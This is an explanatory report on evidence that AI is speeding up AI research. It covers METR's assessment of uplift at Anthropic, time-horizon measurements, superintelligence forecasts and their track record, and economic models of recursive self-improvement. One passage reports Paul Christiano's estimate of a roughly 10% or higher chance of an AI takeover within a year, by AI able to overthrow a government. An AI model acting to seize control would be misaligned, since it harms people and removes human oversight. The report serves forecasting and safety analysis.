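Anthropic's employees gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to ten, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

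People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are much better, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, so it probably isn't slowing them down. The trial still shows that experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

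A gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's employees overstate the gain by a similar proportion, a reported speedup of 12 times would mean their work had become roughly six to eight times as valuable. That is within Cotra's range of four to nine, though the staff may be exaggerating by more than METR's respondents.

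Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold labour uplift very unlikely. Such an uplift would benefit Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one hour. The post says that being persuaded of it would radically shorten its author's timelines.

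A controlled trial would provide better evidence than a poll, but such trials have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. People who benefit most from AI are presumably the most reluctant to give it up, so a trial without them would probably underestimate AI's effect. Some of the remaining participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

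### Does faster coding mean faster research?

AI has had its clearest effect on coding, which is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five for coding and five for reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 hours, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so productivity would only double. For a tenfold gain, the whole project would have to take one hour, so AI would also have to make the other work more than five times faster.

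Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, examined how strong this bottleneck is at Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, as in the example, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would need at most twice as much code, not eight times as much.

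The bottleneck must therefore be less severe than the example assumes, unless much of the extra code is useless. When code is quick to write, a researcher can run five experiments instead of spending time choosing the most promising one. Kwa used a Cobb–Douglas function here too, giving coding and other work equal weight and holding the amount of other work fixed. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa tried other assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work, and most of them gave nearly the same answer.

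Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, however. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. In METR's early trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code. Programmers may also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The same formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's central estimate, which accounts for such problems, is about 2.5.

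Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.5 is far below Cotra's ten, but Kwa used data from April to June and counted only the benefit of AI that writes code, whereas Cotra was estimating the total benefit in October. In Kwa's model, coding alone could produce an uplift of ten only if researchers wrote a hundred times as much code. They could also reach ten by producing 25 times as much code and four times as much of everything else. Whether Cotra is right therefore depends largely on how much AI now helps with choosing experiments and understanding their results. Anthropic said in April that the gains were mostly in engineering and not in research judgement. An uplift of ten in October would mean that this had changed quickly or that the value of extra code had grown enormously.

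Kwa's result can also be used to check METR's. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 1.35 times as fast, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. This is near the bottom of METR's plausible range, and Kwa's data were already several months old when METR finished its work.

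### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to over 26% in August. This share is a closer measure of what recursive self-improvement requires than lines of code, because leading research involves making decisions as well as carrying them out. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

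A quarter of the research by quantity may be much less than a quarter by importance. METR said after August that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. That statement and Anthropic's figure can both be true if Claude mainly leads smaller projects, or if people check its decisions on the projects it leads. The figure also depends on whom Anthropic counts as leading when a person suggests an idea, Claude plans and runs the experiment, and the person judges the result.

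Anthropic is not the only company reporting such a change. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, described two disclosures by leading AI companies in one week of September, both indicating that AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. OpenAI published figures that month on how its staff use AI agents. Heavy use shows that employees find agents worth running, but usage can grow much faster than research output, because an agent that makes a hundred attempts at a problem uses far more computing than one that solves it the first time. No outside group has published an assessment of acceleration at OpenAI comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

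### Time horizons

METR also tracks public models by their time horizon, a measure that doesn't depend on a company's internal records. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR pays people with the relevant expertise to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

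In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that they completed about half of the tasks that take a person that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour task would take a person more than three working days, though a model may finish it much sooner.

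Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's original analysis, in March 2025, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. By this measure too, progress is about twice as fast as before. But the tasks have changed, and the comparison covers a longer period than METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it doesn't show that the acceleration began in late 2025 or that AI caused it.

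The measure is becoming harder to use because METR needs tasks that the best models can't already do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, METR has to guess how much longer a task would need to be for the model to fail half the time.

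Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two people do every one, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work before testing any models. At the current rate of progress, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to 32 hours in about a month. The tasks in each later set would have to be longer still, and few experts have weeks to spend on a test.

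The human times also become less meaningful as tasks get longer. Two good programmers may take similar amounts of time to fix a small error, but one could easily take twice as long as the other on a project of several weeks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models already usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. When a model does better work than the person who set the time, that time no longer describes the model's ability well.

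Much research has no answer that can be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving at tasks that are difficult to score, but progress on these tasks is harder to express as a single number. In METR's June tests, Mythos 5 misunderstood subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Good judgement about what to measure is part of research taste, and a model could lack that judgement even if it had a very long time horizon on checkable tasks.

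## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how accurate have they been?

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic. Others still have medians of 2040 or later, though some of them answered before the report appeared.

### Forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project agreed that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

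Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a similar forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He was thinking of AI so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of controlling it, and Patel's introduction describes it as able to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

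Mowshowitz thought forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but worried that some were overreacting. He gave somewhat under a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down. He also reported that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He and Kokotajlo compared their views in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly lower probability for a slightly longer period. His median for full automation is 2040.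 Patel reports that the two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either one justifies having a plan.

Larger groups give later dates, but most of their forecasts are older. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews forecasting methods. In February, METR published Kwa's eight-parameter simplification of the AI Futures Model.

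| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown | 16 November 2026 |
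| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | 18 November 2026 |
| Patel, according to Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated | 18 November 2026 |
| Erdil, to Patel | AI beyond every human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated | 27 November 2026 |
| Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | 27 November 2026 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | If it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
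| Superforecasters on the same panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047 | If it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Kwa's model for METR | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 | None stated | February 2026 |
| Prediction markets, according to Sarma and colleagues | AGI, variously defined | 2030s | None stated | Early 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would do so if it happened. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered, 264 had also taken part in the panel's first survey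 in the summer of 2025.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century. Assuming it does, the chance was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 median therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2039 to 20% (0.8 × 0.25) and moves the median to about 2057. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but it makes the disagreement with the AI Futures Project clearer, since the project gives a more demanding milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028. METR's report can't explain most of that gap, because in April the project's dates were already much earlier than the panel's.

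Forecasts from prediction markets and surveys of AI researchers have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus shortened from about fifty years to about five. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact years, which depend on how the question is worded and how the answers are analysed. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts must judge how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

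### How the AI Futures Project makes its estimates

The AI Futures Model simulates how compute, human labour and AI's own contribution drive AI progress. Each forecaster chooses a range for every uncertain quantity. The computer runs the simulation many times, drawing new values from these ranges each time, and records when each run reaches a milestone.

At first the model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters disliked this because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

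Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. He guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. That date depends heavily on inputs that are hard to measure. Starting from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives May 2027. Keeping the five-month doubling time but starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

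All three methods in the full model gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

In November, the project started from METR's findings instead. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index that METR used had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or about 1.9 times as fast. If METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase is right, the speedup due to AI is:

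1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This means AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. *AI 2027* reaches the same point about five months later. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup would put the speedup from AI alone between 1.2 and 2.6.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

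| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Reported labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The trends in Anthropic's chart of how far its research tasks are automated continue | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last, and this effect keeps growing | December 2027, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago |
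| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software is enough to sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The first two dates for research taste differ because one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more research, so their dates could be too late. Their dates could also be too early if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. The extrapolations roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because several use data from Anthropic and could all be wrong in the same direction if that data is misleading.

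The project filtered the full model by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI sped up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. That may not be absurd, since one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, cited preliminary results in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But METR had found in June that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended task. When the project also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the remaining runs grew more slowly and gave later dates.

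A speedup of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of the August distributions, Kokotajlo's. The filter therefore relies on runs that the project had recently considered very unlikely.

How much a forecaster should update after such a surprise depends on how much they trust METR's estimate. For example, a forecaster might give the speedup a 4% chance and expect METR to detect a real one 80% of the time. If METR would also report a speedup 20% of the time when there is none, its report raises the chance to only 14%. If METR would make that mistake 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 62%. These rates are invented, but the filter treats the 1.7 as if METR could not be wrong. The project's overall forecast is more cautious than the filter's median of February.

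Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong inputs or faults in the model's structure could explain the surprise. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is nearly an Automated Coder.

An earlier change, meant to correct the model, may have contributed by making it less accurate. The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. Less than a year later, METR found a large speedup at a company where people still mostly directed the research.

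### How the project's dates have changed

The project's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table gives medians unless it says otherwise.

| Date of forecast | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | More general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 (Lifland, for a slightly stronger milestone) | | 2028 (Kokotajlo, for the intelligence explosion) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | | End of 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
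| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | | About 18 months sooner than before |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027 (all authors) | 35–65% before 2028 |

When *AI 2027* appeared, some of its authors had median forecasts as late as the early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In 2025, the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026, he still thought the later date looked better.

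The April 2026 revision was based partly on new data and partly on judgement. METR had improved its time-horizon tests and evaluated more models, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to four. According to the AI Futures Project, he also lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, lowering this requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, new methods again gave slightly earlier dates, and METR's report was the largest reason for the November revision.

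### The grading of *AI 2027*

The project also checks its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast each measure moved relative to the scenario. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading companies would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

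They found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they revised this to about 75% in July 2026. The original average gave equal weight to each category of predictions. Giving equal weight to each prediction instead raises it to 75%, though they consider that method worse.

Some of *AI 2027*'s predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software errors, the prediction was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. AI's contribution to research was also below the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario.

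The August update put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. This range isn't strictly comparable with the first figure because the AI Futures Project had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The project also recorded some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and leading American companies had not secured themselves against AI agents. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although the project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

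In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) rates the accuracy of *AI 2027* much lower. He used OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in real work inside the companies. By his estimate, *AI 2027* implied that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time would be 111 times as long as they were at OpenAI and 114 times as long as they were at Google. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found time horizons, which measure this task length, almost exactly on pace, advancing at 1.04 times the speed in a central run of their 2025 model.

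Both results can be right, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Part of the difference may also come from an error in the graph the project originally published, since progress was only 0.66 times as fast as it showed. But if the purpose of a time horizon is to predict when AI can do a company's research, Naam's comparison is more relevant. However, METR found a speedup at Anthropic, which counts against Naam because AI could hardly have caused it if it were useless for real research.

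### How accurate have other forecasters been?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

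Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for this was about 2054. Todd says that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

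The Forecasting Research Institute panel had a similar problem. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Someone who underestimated a few months of progress could still be right about 2050, but the error gives some reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too late.

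Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and worried about AI's risks. Their median forecasts were close to the final scores on most benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

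Half of the people in that survey expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of people who expected this to happen later, so good predictions of next year's benchmark scores don't show whose timeline is right. Epoch AI cites Erdil and Lifland as two people who disagree mainly about how much a high score means for the real world.

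### How reliable are the dates?

A good forecaster may revise often as new evidence arrives, but can't know beforehand in which direction. Someone whose dates move earlier every time has probably been reacting too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. Mowshowitz criticized many forecasters for this in November, writing that they should have made much of the change months before and had not needed METR to tell them what AI companies were already saying. Three revisions are too few to prove that the project reacts too slowly, especially as it had moved its dates later the year before.

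The size of the revisions is more worrying. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was almost four years away, and by August 2026 it was 15 months away. A government that had planned around the first date would have lost more than half of the time it thought it had left. Kokotajlo's August range from a 10% to a 90% chance ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, which seems narrow given that his median had just moved by two years. Halstead's 90% date was 2050 and Lifland's was 2070, so their forecasts left more room for revisions of this size.

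Nobody can yet check whether forecasters who give such milestones a 50% chance are right half the time, because none of the milestones has clearly arrived. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. They also note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They recommend that governments prepare for several dates instead of relying on one.

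There is better evidence about which subjects forecasters understand. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its claims about politics and culture were wrong. Nardo argues that AI's course now depends more on politics and culture, so past success may be a poor guide to future accuracy. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown, so predicting when superintelligence will actually arrive requires forecasting politics as well.

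## How quickly could automated AI research lead to superintelligence?

Forecasters have to estimate separately when AI will take over AI research and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The time between these two events is the most intense part of the transition period, because AI would be improving faster than ever while people still had major decisions to make about it. Its length also determines whether governments can follow Leicht's advice and wait for AGI before working out a policy on superintelligence.

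Cotra thinks automated AI research could lead to superintelligence quickly. If the recent acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration will compound only if AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### A simple feedback model

Economists describe these effects with a model that they first used for other technologies. It relates the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given amount of compute, to all the research that anyone has done so far:

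software level = (cumulative research)^r

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Doubling research makes software four times as good if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r = 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research done each month therefore grows in proportion to software efficiency.

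For software to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But AI also does research twice as fast as it did then, so each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1, which makes the result less than 1, and slows down when r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

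| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 11 days | 13 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.6 years | 13 years |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 15 months. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the formula must stop working before then.

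The totals also depend on the assumption that the first doubling takes three months. Genewein and colleagues estimate that past algorithmic progress was threefold a year, or one doubling every 7.6 months, so a three-month doubling implies that AI has already sped up this progress by a factor of about 2.5. If the first doubling took six months instead, every total would be twice as long.

Nobody knows whether ten doublings, which would make software about 1,000 times as efficient, would be enough for superintelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that scores on Epoch AI's capability index rise by about 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold. If a gain in software efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in compute, ten doublings would add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point gain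 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Several estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2 from progress in computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, found higher values, while Erdil and colleagues had found a lower one for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and compares the earlier ones. The last column of the table shows the simple model's result for each estimate, again assuming that the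 first doubling takes three months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 | 7–30 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 19 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 10 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 17 months |
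| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 5 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 25 months |

The ten doublings would take about nine months at one end of Tadepalli's range and about 900 years at the other. The 900-year figure isn't a forecast, since people would build more chips in the meantime. But the range is too wide for the data to show whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

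The estimates may also be biased. Compute grew rapidly in the years they cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this would make r look larger than it is. Research input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

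Most of the estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model. Tadepalli therefore started from the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That figure comes from a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training. Better public data may be slow to arrive, because many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024 (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

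Even a perfect estimate of r for the past might not hold in the future. Some gains are available only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so r could fall as researchers use them up. But better software may produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them, in which case research would grow faster than the simple model assumes.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the simple model, quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

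Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a chip does on tasks AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform). Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, research ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips supply no more AI labour, but that labour has to cover more and more tasks.

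Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. This implies a return on capability of 3.45, above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07 (see the table), so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Its return was the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

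Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. They take r to be about 1 and use the figure of 6.5 index points. On these assumptions, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models gained 16 points. This is only about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

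Their calculation, published in September, used a staff survey from April. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point over those 16 points would have required productivity to rise about ninefold. Cotra's guess of a tenfold labour uplift in October is about that large, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company's models had gained more points by then and labour is only one input to research. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

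### Can more thinking replace experiments?

So far the model has included only research labour, but researchers also need compute to run experiments. If AI labour is a good substitute for experiments, a company with a million AI researchers can plan each experiment so carefully that it needs to run far fewer. If it is a poor substitute, most of those researchers will be waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics. Research effort is a kind of average of compute and labour, and a number called σ (sigma) determines how far the scarcer of the two holds the average down:

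research effort = [γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra and Kwa used. The next table gives both inputs equal weight and shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
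| 0 (no substitution) | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

When σ is below 1, extra labour can increase research effort only up to a limit. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double it. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if progress would also explode with a constant number of human researchers, a condition they find fairly implausible.

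A bottleneck can slow progress substantially even without imposing a ceiling. At σ = 1 with equal weights, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%, so r must exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating. With r = 1.5, the ten doublings would take about 53 months instead of 13.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

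But larger models may need larger experiments, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the best current models a company could afford. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

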